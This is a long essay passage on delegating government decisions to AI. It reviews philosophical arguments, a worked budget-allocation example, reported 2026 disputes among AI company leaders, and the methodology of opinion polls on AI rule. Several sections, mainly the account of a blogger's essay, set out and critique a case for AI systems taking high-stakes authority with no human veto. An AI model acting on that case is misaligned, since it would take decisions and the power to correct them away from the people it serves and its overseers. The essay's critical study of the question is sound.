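A modest hope is that AI would treat like cases alike. Two caseworkers can reach different decisions on the same disability claim, but a program that applies fixed rules will decide it the same way every time. However, someone has to define which cases are alike. If the program records that a woman cannot climb stairs but has no field for which floor she lives on, it will make the same mistake for everyone in her position. In *The New Imbroglio*, the legal scholar Hildebrandt (2016) distinguishes legal certainty from both arbitrary decisions and the rigid application of rules. She wants computational judgements to be open to scrutiny, and courts to be able to annul them. That would keep much of the gain in consistency, but people would again be involved in the hardest cases.

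Supporters also hope that AI would be honest. An AI system has no career to protect and no use for a bribe, and Sætra adds that if power corrupts, a ruler with no moral character to corrupt has an advantage. According to The Loop's *Chatbot politicians*, advocates present AI candidates as neutral experts who champion the will of the people. The Loop calls this idea populist because it divides society into a corrupt elite and good people.

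A more practical objection is that a system is only as impartial as the people who configure it. Automation may end the bribery of individual caseworkers, but it gives people much more reason to bribe whoever sets the eligibility threshold. Sætra concedes that putting AI in power partly means putting its makers in power, and that most of them want to maximise profit. His remedy is robust supervision, which depends on the supervisors being honest.

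Defenders also expect AI to weigh more evidence than any minister could. Sætra cites the AI Economist, a system that set taxes in a simulated economy, raising productivity and reducing inequality. He also cites WeBuildAI, in which people helped design an algorithm for matching food donations with recipients. It made deliveries more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer. He calls such examples limited and hypothetical. AI has become much more capable since then, but a government still cannot test a tax policy as thoroughly as a simulation can. The effects may take ten years to appear, and nobody can rerun those years with a different policy. Models can also fail when the world changes, as many did when people's behaviour during Covid-19 no longer matched the training data. Sætra therefore makes human intervention and backup systems a condition of his proposal.

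*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) takes the argument from long-term effects furthest. The pseudonymous blogger, who wrote the essay while visiting the research organisation Forethought, thinks that future AI systems could be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people, and that they should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. First, people would need strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims, and the systems would need to have done well at less important decisions, such as running a company.

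The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues against having AI advise while humans keep a veto, on the grounds that letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve the former world champion's chess. The blogger also expects the most valuable advice to be advice that people would ignore, for instance about the suffering of wild animals. This makes the argument hard to test, because a recommendation that nearly everyone finds wrong could come from better judgement or from a fault in the system. A veto would block the recommendation in either case, but without one people would have to live with the results of any fault. The blogger proposes testing the system's philosophical skill before giving it power and having a legal process for taking that power back. That process would help only if people trusted their own judgement enough to use it against the system's advice.

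Long-term planning also involves a choice of values. An AI system may predict how many homes a sea wall would save in 2080, but someone has to decide how much those homes should matter compared with a school that needs a roof now.

Other proposals would use AI to follow citizens' wishes more closely. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman describes the physicist César Hidalgo's idea of replacing politicians with personal AI agents. Citizens would train the agents on their own views, and the agents would negotiate laws with one another. Lechterman also discusses the writer Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", in which data on people's journeys, purchases and searches would supplement or replace their votes. Such data are far more detailed than a vote every few years.

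Language models can already describe some political views well. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote statements about abortion policy. Each participant was assigned one, and 84 per cent said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

However, being able to describe a woman's view on abortion does not give a system the right to bargain with it. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want from the law. A man who gambles online every night might vote to ban gambling advertisements. Lechterman adds that both proposals neglect how people work out many of their preferences by arguing with one another. The experts who designed Hidalgo's agents would be "de facto kingmakers". Voting is probably the only legitimate way to authorise their power, so citizens would be electing representatives again. Lazar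 and Manuali would use language models to strengthen public debate but keep them out of formal decisions, where people with unequal power and deep disagreements need a fair and transparent procedure.

### A health budget for two regions

A simple example can show how much of a political decision is calculation. Suppose a health ministry has €100 million to divide between two regions with equal populations. The coast has large hospitals, while the hills have scattered villages where nurses spend much of the day driving. In both regions, each extra million does less good than the one before. The coast gains 400√*x* years of healthy life from *x* million euros, and the hills gain 300√*x* from the same amount.

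The ministry might want to gain as many healthy years as possible in total. Or it might want to do as much as it can for whichever region gains less, which in this case means both regions gain the same.

| Goal | Money for the coast | Money for the hills | Years gained on the coast | Years gained in the hills | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most years in total | €64m | €36m | 3,200 | 1,800 | 5,000 |
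| Most for the region that gains less | €36m | €64m | 2,400 | 2,400 | 4,800 |

An AI system could help by finding both splits. For the highest total, it would move money between the regions until the last million bought about 25 years in each. It could also show the ministry that equal gains would mean 200 fewer years overall, and that spending €10 million on a treatment that does not work would be a mistake under either goal. Better data could correct the ministry's estimate if it had misjudged how much good a nurse does in the hills.

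But the system could not calculate whether 600 more years in the hills justify 800 fewer on the coast. More data would not help, because the table already assumes that the ministry knows exactly what its money will buy.

A programmer could hide this choice without meaning to. Suppose the system maximises total years but multiplies those gained in the hills by a weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 16/9 (about 1.78) increases the hills' share from €36 million to €64 million. That €28 million difference depends on a single number in a settings file, which a member of parliament might take for a technical detail.

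Designers can keep the choice visible by having the system present several ways to divide the budget and the consequences of each. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of health spending in Thailand, takes this approach, keeping competing values separate so that people can see and discuss the trade-offs. The system assists the decision, but people still choose how to divide the money.

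### Who sets the goals

Citing another 2016 work by Hildebrandt, König objects that AI can only optimise for goals fixed in advance. In Hildebrandt's view, people arrive at those goals by interpreting shared values in competing ways, living with the resulting rules and then reconsidering both. In the two-region budget example, everyone might favour "fair" health spending until they discover that they mean different things by it. The comparison with chess fails for the same reason, since Carlsen and the beginner agree on what counts as winning.

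Sætra replies that people should choose the goals and AI should carry them out. Elected politicians could continue to choose the goals, or citizens could take part more directly through projects like WeBuildAI. He thinks politics might even attract more people if it dealt only with basic values, because they would no longer need to master the details of policy.

Basic values, however, leave most of the decision open. A parliament could vote unanimously for "better health, fairly shared" without telling the system how to divide the €100 million. To do that, it would have to choose how much weight to give fairness relative to better health. It would then have made the decision itself, and the system would only do the arithmetic. A real budget contains thousands of such weights, far more than a parliament could debate, so whoever configures the system would choose most of them.

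Defenders can fairly answer that civil servants already make many of these choices and that few voters notice. Sætra asks only whether AI would improve on current government, and a carefully configured system might well do better than officials who pay little attention to these choices. Parliament could also review the most important weights each year. Members for the coast might accept equal gains in principle, then change their minds when they learn that a maternity ward would close. Elected goal-setting is most convincing where such corrections are easy to make, as with a yearly budget, and least convincing where the first decision is hard to undo.

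According to König, Nadia Urbinati argued in 2014 that democracy depends on pluralism and continued contest, so citizens must always be able to challenge decisions and renegotiate the rules. This objection would apply even if parliament could specify its goals perfectly. If a government claims to have calculated the best solution, its opponents seem simply mistaken, and there seems to be no reason to keep arguing. But people who lose out one year need to be able to organise, persuade others and win the next. Contest may also improve decisions, because opponents have a motive to look for mistakes. In *Is Democracy Computable?*, Hildebrandt (2021) argues that agonism, the open clash of opposing positions, makes decisions more robust.

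Lechterman argues that if AI could reliably govern better, and its makers had dealt with bias, hacking and manipulation, people who value democracy only for its results would have to regard delegating government to AI as a moral obligation. He also doubts that an appeal to equality would justify keeping democracy. A dictator ranks above everyone else, but an AI ruler would not be a member of society and would enjoy no privileges. This holds only if the AI system rules alone. If a ministry or company can change its weights, the people who do so have the kind of superior status that egalitarians object to.

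People may still want to live under laws of their own making. Lechterman takes this wish seriously but suspects that many would give it up for a large reduction in injustice. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, finds that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by whoever is likeliest to decide correctly, do not apply to rule by AI. He offers a more definite version of the concern about self-made laws, which is that a people needs the chance to build up a record of moral achievement together. On this view, a country that ended child labour after a long campaign achieved something it would not have if an AI system had ended child labour for it. Losing that achievement would be a real loss, but it would be hard to justify the wait to a child who had to work in a factory during the campaign.

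Some defenders of expert rule reject the demand for a justification that every reasonable citizen could accept. The philosopher David Estlund argues that even rule by wise experts would fail to meet this demand. Thomas Mulligan replies that every plausible form of government, including democracy, would fail too. If he is right, the objection is not a reason to reject AI rule in particular.

### Removing a bad ruler

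Ministers have a reason to listen to voters, who can remove them from office. An AI system doesn't fear removal, and citizens can have it switched off only if they can make its controllers do it.

Sætra accepts that elected politicians could not answer for an AI system in the same way they answer for civil servants, because they would have less control over it. He suggests making the system's producers legally liable or having a human council supervise it. Liability helps when a system malfunctions, for example by miscalculating pensions, but not when it follows its instructions exactly and most people hate the result. A council could deal with that case if citizens elected its members and the members could replace the system. The council would then hold much of the power that parliaments hold today, and voters would have to judge its members on decisions that none of them had made.

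The council might also be unable to understand the system. Sætra would have the council judge it by its results, much as politicians rely on economists whose methods they cannot follow. Volkov (2025) offers defenders another reply in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*. He argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads rulers to violate the public's rights and their own obligations. Since algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, he concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. But the officials who install an algorithm do have obligations to the public. If a woman loses her housing benefit and nobody can tell her why, she has a complaint against those officials.

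Bentham's Bulldog worries that a company or government might build an AI system to serve its own interests. The essay proposes, among other things, that governments act only on plans that the leading models from several developers all support. This would make it harder for any one company to insert its own preferences. It would help less with biases that the developers share, and the officials who wrote the question for all the models could still influence the answer.

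### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies quarreled publicly over these arguments. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), and in many cases should, if this can be done safely. Their reasoning resembles Sætra's. Once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters, they think refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical, just as it would make little sense to prefer human drivers once self-driving cars are safer.

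Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps on the basis of human values. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

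Rival executives had rejected the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek article by Castro (2026). Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Axios that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

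Amodei responded the day the Axios report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions do not justify giving up self-government. Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks can save lives, though automation may sometimes need to slow down or stop.

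Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its story. In his post, Amodei pointed to essays in which he had defended democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the post did not address his earlier remarks about turning decisions over to AI.

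The executives state similar positions on who should govern, as Castro also observes. But all of them run companies that sell increasingly autonomous AI, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of a handover will add to a public backlash. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of how much authority their products will eventually have.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a cancer drug, because regulators and doctors still decide whether patients receive it. It is much less clear inside a government, where completing a task can be a way of governing. When Australia's aged care tool assigns a level of funding, it determines how much help an older person gets at home. If a system divided the health budget between the coast and the hills, whoever chose the weight it used would be governing both regions.

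## Why surveys give such different answers

In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) found that only 4 per cent of US adults said AI should play a big role in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Less than five months later, Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* found that 41 per cent of likely voters under 40 supported taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an AI system control most public policy. In Europe, IE University had found 51 per cent in favour of giving an algorithm seats in parliament. The difference in age explains some of the tenfold gap between the American polls, but probably not all of it. Much of the rest comes from the wording of the questions, and some may come from people who answered without reading them.

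### Questions that offer more than AI

Pollsters can raise support for AI by pairing it with something popular. IE University's question offered a smaller parliament as well as an algorithm, and König suspects that some respondents mainly wanted fewer politicians. His own results are consistent with this. Both surveys used online panels, and IE University found 46 per cent of Germans in favour. But when König asked Germans about AI that replaces politicians, without mentioning the size of parliament, only about 10 per cent scored three or higher on a five-point scale. The offer of a smaller parliament probably does not explain the whole gap, because IE University also gave respondents no undecided option.

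The Rasmussen poll's question about the world's largest militaries tied AI to a popular cause. It proposed putting them under an AI system "with the express purpose of reducing the number of people who die from war" (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2025). A respondent who thinks the system would start wars has to reject a proposal whose stated purpose is to save lives.

The poll's other two questions about AI began with complaints about government. Before asking about lawmakers, Rasmussen told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with how effective officials, agencies and politicians were. Before asking whether AI should determine people's rights, it told them that many Americans were dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. This wording reminds people of a grievance, implies that others share it and presents the proposal as a remedy. Rasmussen did not tell respondents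 who would run the system or how it might fail.

Rasmussen did not ask a random half of its sample the same questions without these preambles, so the number of points they added is unknown. Background information doesn't always change answers. In the German wind turbine experiment, the reminder about the energy conflict had no detectable effect. König also introduced his questions with examples of AI assisting or replacing professionals, which should have made respondents more favourable if anything, but he still found little support for AI in place of politicians.

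The Heartland Institute, the free-market think tank that paid for the survey, had no obvious wish to promote AI government. The director of its Emerging Issues Center called the results evidence of "an incredibly dangerous trajectory". But a high figure is as useful to someone warning against AI government as to someone promoting it.

### Comparisons and conditions

Questions that compare AI with distrusted politicians tend to produce higher figures than questions about AI alone, because a person who would put neither in charge can still say that AI would do better. Readers can easily mistake that answer for consent to be ruled by AI. In CIP's surveys, 36.6 per cent thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives, but only 3.7 per cent chose to have it decide for them.

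All three of Rasmussen's questions about AI contained the condition "if AI continues to improve". Respondents could therefore imagine different systems, from a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes to a machine that never makes any. Agreeing also commits them to nothing today, since they can later decide that AI has not improved enough.

Asking people to consider future improvements in AI seems to raise support less than one might expect. Pew asked Americans whether AI would ever reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. Only 13 per cent said yes in June 2025, the same share as in August 2024. König asked respondents to bear in mind that AI would probably become more advanced, and they remained sceptical. But Pew's question was about personal decisions, and many people were unsure. Between the two polls, the share who ruled out such trust fell from 63 to 54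 per cent, while the share who were not sure rose from 23 to 33 per cent. A poll that pushes unsure people to take a side could therefore find much more support, or much more opposition, without anyone having changed their mind.

### The level of authority

Pew asked the same 2,505 people about AI in government decisions and about AI that searches for fraud in benefit claims.

| Role AI should play, per cent | Big role | Small role | No role | Not sure |
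|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 | 13 |
| Searching for fraud in benefit claims | 32 | 38 | 15 | 14 |

A journalist could report 4, 27, 32 or 70 per cent as "support for AI in government" from this one table, depending on the task and on whether they count a small role for AI. König found a similar pattern in Germany. Of the six uses of AI he studied, only routine administration scored above the middle of the scale, and support was lowest where AI would replace politicians or stand for election.

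Even Pew's 4 per cent is not an exact measure of support for delegation. Someone who chose a "big role" might want AI to advise ministers on everything without making decisions, and someone who chose a "small role" might want it to decide a few minor matters alone. If everyone who favours delegation would give AI at least a small role, support among American adults at that time was at most about 27 per cent, excluding those who were not sure.

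Rasmussen's respondents distinguished much less between the proposals. Support was 41 per cent for AI control of policy, 36 per cent for AI deciding people's rights and 35 per cent for AI command of the largest militaries. All three would give AI enormous power, so a person who accepts one might well accept the others. The similar figures could also result from some respondents agreeing with whatever the pollster proposed.

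### Careless answers in opt-in samples

An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for online surveys, usually for a small reward. Some rush through the questions, and some lie about who they are to qualify. Pew Research Center calls these people "bogus respondents". In Pew's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, then its vice president of methods, estimated that someone using five AI bots to fill in opt-in surveys could earn $30,000 a month. The same person could earn about $22 a month from Pew's own panel, which is invitation-only.

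The best-known example of the problem comes from a poll on other subjects. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". The poll used an opt-in sample, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). In January 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 adults five of the poll's questions, with the same wording and format. Pew had recruited these people by post from a random sample of home addresses. Its *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that only 3 per cent of those under 30 agreed with the Holocaust statement. In the same age group, 23 per cent opposed legal abortion, compared with 48 per cent in the opt-in poll.

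In February 2022, Pew caught careless respondents in an opt-in sample by asking whether they had a licence to operate a class of nuclear submarine, which almost no Americans have. Among adults under 30, 12 per cent said yes, as did 24 per cent of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else.

Careless respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, so these results do not mean that people in those groups answer surveys badly. Careless respondents may make these claims because researchers look for both groups, and a false identity opens up more paid surveys. Surveys also tend to ask about Hispanic origin with a yes-or-no question, and careless respondents tend to say yes.

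Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured the problem on a larger scale, using a November 2024 survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents. The survey included four trap questions to which the honest answer was almost certainly no. Six per cent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Nine per cent said they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, 8 per cent said they had served on a rare class of icebreaker, and 10 per cent said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18 per cent answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

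Kennedy says opt-in polls may still match random samples when measuring what all adults think about a familiar topic, such as the president's performance. They do worst on rare attitudes and on young adults, and a poll about young people who want AI to replace lawmakers may involve both.

### How much careless answers can add

A simple formula shows the size of the effect:

observed support = (1 − *c*) × *s* + *c* × *a*

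Careless respondents can inflate a poll's estimate of support if they agree with the proposal more often than careful respondents do. Suppose a poll has 1,000 respondents, of whom 20 per cent are careless. Of the 800 careful respondents, 30 per cent support the proposal, which makes 240. Of the 200 careless ones, 85 per cent agree, which makes 170. The poll therefore reports 410 supporters, or 41 per cent, which is 11 percentage points higher than support among careful respondents.

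These inputs are illustrative, not an estimate of what happened in Rasmussen's poll. They reproduce its headline figure, but other numbers would too. The 20 per cent share is close to the 18 per cent that Mercer's traps caught, but the 85 per cent agreement rate is only an assumption. The table shows what a reported 41 per cent would mean under other assumptions.

| Support among careful respondents if a poll reports 41% | Half of careless respondents agree | 70% agree | 85% agree |
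|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of respondents are careless | 40% | 38% | 36% |
| 20% are careless | 39% | 34% | 30% |
| 30% are careless | 37% | 29% | 22% |

Careless respondents hardly affect this result if they choose at random between yes and no. They affect it more if they lean towards yes, but even then no row of the table comes close to 4 per cent. Careless answers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the Rasmussen and Pew figures.

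Under this formula, careless respondents add *c* × (*a* − *s*) to the result, so they inflate it most when real support is low. If 20 per cent of respondents are again careless and 85 per cent of those agree, true support of 3 per cent would appear as 19 per cent, much as happened with the Holocaust question.

Careless answering explains the abortion result less well. To raise opposition from 23 to 48 per cent, careless people would have to make up about a third of the supposed young adults, even if every one of them gave the answer opposed to abortion, so the two samples probably differed in other ways as well. The agreement rate also varies with the question, because careless respondents have other habits besides saying yes. Those who gave nonsensical written answers in Mercer's survey favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points, whichever name came first. In an earlier Pew study,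 opt-in respondents who said yes to nearly everything favoured Joe Biden just as heavily when asked about 2020. Mercer thinks many of them simply choose the candidate who won.

### How to tell whether a poll has the problem

The most convincing test is to repeat a survey's question word for word with a random sample, as Pew did. If support falls sharply, the wording cannot explain the difference.

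A cheaper test is to ask a random half of the respondents whether AI should take over most policy decisions, and the other half whether human lawmakers should keep them. In the example with 1,000 people, 41 per cent would agree with the first statement. If every careful respondent has an opinion, 73 per cent would agree with the second (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 85). These add up to 114 per cent, and the extra 14 points come from people who agree with anything. The second result implies 27 per cent support for AI, and averaging that with the 41 per cent gives 34, much closer to the true 30.

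Pollsters can also vary the order of the answers. In Mercer's survey, moving an answer to the top of the list raised its share by 7 points on average. Excluding respondents who had failed a trap question reduced the effect to 3 points.

Readers can look for signs of careless yes-saying in a completed poll by checking whether people who said yes to unrelated questions also supported the proposal more often. In the tables from Rasmussen Reports, support for AI control of policy was 59 per cent among people who said they had dated someone from an app in the past year and 33 per cent among those who said they had not. Careless yes-saying would produce a gap like this, but so would a real difference in opinion, since people who let an algorithm find them a partner may be more comfortable with algorithms in general.

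Rasmussen Reports' *Methodology* describes automated calls to random telephone numbers, plus an online panel for people without landlines. It mentions no attention checks, so it is unclear how many answers were careless. Rasmussen Reports says that such panels help it reach younger people, so the panel probably supplied many of the answers in a survey of voters under 40. The stated margin of error of 3 points covers only random sampling error, not careless answers or the effect of a leading preamble.

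### Which findings survive

Neither 41 nor 51 per cent is a sound estimate of how many people want an AI system to govern. High support among young people in opt-in samples also needs confirmation, because careless respondents often pretend to be young. The Global Dialogues finding that 28 per cent would let AI overrule existing rules or authorities needs confirmation too, because careless answers most inflate support for radical minority views of this kind.

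The low figures also have problems. CIP's 3.7 per cent comes from a question that let people keep the decision for themselves, and Pew's 4 per cent leaves out everyone who would give AI a small role. Careless answers probably did not distort CIP's figure much. If, for example, a fifth of its respondents had picked at random from five options, their answers alone would have given the AI 4 per cent, more than the total CIP found.

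Differences in support within one survey are more reliable than the levels of support. If careless people agree equally often with two proposals, the observed gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *c*, so 20 per cent careless respondents would shrink a true gap of 25 points to 20. Careless respondents therefore hide differences more easily than they create them. The same holds for experiments that assign versions of a question at random, because each version gets a similar share of careless people. Starke and Lünich's finding that Germans liked the AI budget less when politicians could not debate it is therefore more reliable than any single rating in their volunteer sample.

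Two patterns hold up well. People accept AI more readily for administrative tasks than for governing, as Pew found in a random sample and König in an online panel. They also prefer AI to help with decisions rather than make them. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, an article about surveys in the UK and Japan, describes people there as open to MPs using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to letting machines make democratic decisions. The evidence of majority opposition to AI in government decisions is also solid for the United States, where 60 per cent of Pew's random sample wanted it to have no role.

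### A better survey

A better survey would start with a probability sample, in which nearly every adult has a known chance of being invited. This costs more and is not enough by itself. Kennedy notes that some recent election polls with random samples were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly.

The survey would include a few trap questions like Pew's. According to Mercer, common checks, such as removing people who finish too fast or always choose the first answer, miss most careless respondents. Stricter checks can make a sample worse. When Pew kept only opt-in respondents whose names and addresses matched a voter register, the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions rose from 7 to 12 per cent. Many honest people had declined to give their details, while some careless ones had given details that matched, perhaps someone else's.

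The wording would vary at random. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) offers a model, an experiment in which 1,198 people in the UK judged decisions on tax, welfare and bail after reading about either a human decision-maker or one of four versions of an AI one. A survey on delegation could ask whether it would be acceptable for someone other than politicians to divide the national health budget between regions, and vary four details:

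- The decision-maker is an AI system or a panel of human experts.
- The health ministry or a named company controls the system or employs the experts.
- Parliament can overturn the decision within 60 days by a simple majority, or nobody can change it for five years.
- The question starts with a sentence about public dissatisfaction with politicians, or it does not.

This makes 16 versions. With 2,000 respondents, only about 125 people would read each version, but 1,000 would read about an AI system and 1,000 about experts, and the other three details would be split evenly too. The survey could then estimate the average effect of each detail to within about four points, or slightly more after weighting. It would also need a "not sure" option, since a third of Pew's respondents chose it when asked about trusting AI with their own decisions.

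Starke and Lünich's budget experiment could not separate dislike of AI from dislike of any decision made without parliament, and including human experts would fill that gap. Naming the controller would show how much support depends on people imagining a system that belongs to nobody. If the 60-day rule raised support by 20 points, many supporters would be agreeing to a trial that parliament could end, which gives AI much less authority than Rasmussen's question described.

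## Which groups and countries favour delegation

Wording changes the overall level of support so much that it is safer to compare groups who answered the same question. These comparisons also matter politically, because a third of the public can win elections if it votes together but may have little influence if it is scattered across every party.

### Young voters in the United States

The most detailed comparisons come from the poll that produced the 41 per cent figure. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely US voters under 40 between 31 October and 2 November 2025 for the Heartland Institute, a free-market group that also campaigns against socialism. Rasmussen lists StoppingSocialism.com as its partner in the survey. Donald Kendal, commenting for Heartland, saw in the results the beginnings of an "AI strong man mentality". The Washington Times (2025) describes him as director of Heartland's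 Socialism Research Center.

The table shows the share of each group that strongly or somewhat supported giving an AI system authority over most public policy, over individual rights and over the world's largest militaries.

| Group | Respondents | Public policy, % | Individual rights, % | Militaries, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,496 | 41 | 36 | 35 |
| Conservative | 509 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Moderate | 460 | 45 | 34 | 33 |
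| Liberal | 446 | 28 | 25 | 24 |
| Hispanic | 224 | 59 | 50 | 46 |
| Black | 224 | 49 | 46 | 43 |
| White | 928 | 33 | 29 | 31 |
| Religion very important | 473 | 54 | 48 | 51 |
| Religion not at all important | 321 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| Strongly approve of Trump | 368 | 57 | 54 | 52 |
| Strongly disapprove of Trump | 568 | 24 | 22 | 24 |

Ideology divides these voters much more than party does. Conservatives were 27 points more likely than liberals to support AI control of policy, but Republicans (46 per cent) were only 4 points ahead of Democrats (42 per cent), a gap that could easily be due to chance. On individual rights, support was 39 per cent in both parties.

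Age also matters, even among people under 40. Support for AI control of policy was 53 per cent among those aged 25 to 29 and 27 per cent among those aged 35 to 39. It was 46 per cent among men and 37 per cent among women. Income made little difference.

The highest figure, 70 per cent, comes from respondents without a high school diploma, but there were only 86 of them. Sampling error alone could move that figure by about 10 points in either direction. The figures for Jewish and Muslim respondents, both 66 per cent, are even less reliable because they come from only 59 and 54 people. Rasmussen's stated margin of 3 points applies only to the whole sample.

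Many of the larger groups overlap. Among the conservatives, 47 per cent strongly approved of Donald Trump, compared with 10 per cent of the liberals. Rasmussen Reports gives results for only one trait at a time, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, religion makes a difference among people with the same politics.

Careless answers may also have exaggerated the differences. Almost a quarter of those who strongly approved of Trump said they had voted for Kamala Harris a year earlier. Some may have changed their minds, but others may have picked the first answer to each question. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) lists "strongly approve" first in the question about Trump, Harris first in the question about the 2024 vote, "very conservative" first in the question on ideology, and "strongly support" first in all three questions about AI. If respondents saw the options in that order,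 someone who always picked the first one would appear in the results as a very conservative Harris voter who strongly approves of Trump and wants AI to govern.

Even if all of the roughly 88 strong Trump approvers who reported voting for Harris had also supported AI control of policy, excluding them would lower support among strong approvers from 57 to about 43 per cent. That is close to the average for the whole sample, but still well above the 24 per cent among strong disapprovers. The direction of the difference therefore looks more reliable than its size.

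### Britain and Japan

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) analyse age, education and politics together to separate their effects in Britain and Japan. In November 2024 they surveyed members of two online panels, YouGov's in the UK and Rakuten Insight's in Japan. Respondents rated their support for AI that helps parliamentarians make better decisions and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", each on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

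The analysis covers 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. It excludes about a quarter of the British respondents and a fifth of the Japanese ones, who skipped a question or answered "don't know", so the results largely omit people without settled views.

*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) used the same surveys to study two kinds of administrative work. The table combines the results of both articles.

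| Average support, from 1 to 5 | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI does simple administrative tasks | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| AI does complex administrative tasks | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| AI helps parliamentarians decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots decide for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Support falls in both Britain and Japan as AI gets closer to political power, but the last step, from assistance to delegation, reduces it much more sharply in Britain. In Japan, delegation scored only about a quarter of a point below assistance.

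The Japanese average of 2.21 is still below the middle of the scale, so Japanese respondents are not necessarily keen on delegation. Their answers to other questions, such as how they rate their politics and whether AI scares them, were also closer together than British answers. If Japanese respondents tend to avoid the ends of a scale, some of the gap between the countries comes from how people fill in surveys.

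Pickering and colleagues used regression to explain differences within each country. Regression estimates how much one trait matters among people who are alike in the others. They ran each analysis twice, first with only background and political traits, then adding general views of AI, such as whether people find it frightening or beneficial. The second version shows how much of a difference remains between people with the same general views of AI.

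| Estimated difference in support for AI deciding for politicians, in points | UK | UK, same views of AI | Japan | Japan, same views of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years older | about −0.4 | about −0.4 | about −0.4 | about −0.4 |
| Woman instead of man | −0.17 | −0.06 (n.s.) | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| University degree | −0.09 (n.s.) | −0.16 | −0.08 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| Far right instead of far left | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 (n.s.) | −0.2 (n.s.) |

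"N.s." marks estimates that are not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them.

Younger people are more willing to delegate in both countries, and their general views of AI do not explain this. In Britain, age has a weaker effect on support for AI that only helps parliamentarians, and this effect disappears after controlling for people's views of AI.

British women favoured delegation less than British men did, mainly because they were warier of AI in general. But in Japan, women favoured it clearly less than even men who had the same views of AI.

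Education has the least obvious effect. British graduates are more favourable than others to AI that helps parliamentarians, and graduates in both countries are more favourable to AI that does simple administrative work. But among people with the same views of AI, graduates are slightly less willing to let it make decisions in place of politicians. This difference is clear only when the analysis controls for views of AI. Graduates seem to distinguish more sharply than others between using AI as a tool and giving it authority.

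The article contradicts itself on whether ideology affects support in Japan. Its regression found no significant effect in any of four versions, and its account of the results agrees. But its introduction and discussion report that support is lower on the right than on the left, and the article suggests this is because conservative Japanese value social harmony and may see AI as disruptive. The regression is the better evidence, so the study shows no ideological difference in Japan that needs explaining.

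In Britain the right is more favourable to delegation, as it is among young Americans, with the reservations above. Pickering and colleagues had not expected the British result, and speculate that conservative Britons associate AI with economic growth and competitiveness. They also note that König found no clear effect of left–right position in Germany.

Together, these traits predict individual opinions poorly. Even with views of AI included, the analysis accounts for only 12 or 13 per cent of the variation in support for delegation, so two British men of the same age, education and politics may well disagree about it.

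### Less democratic countries

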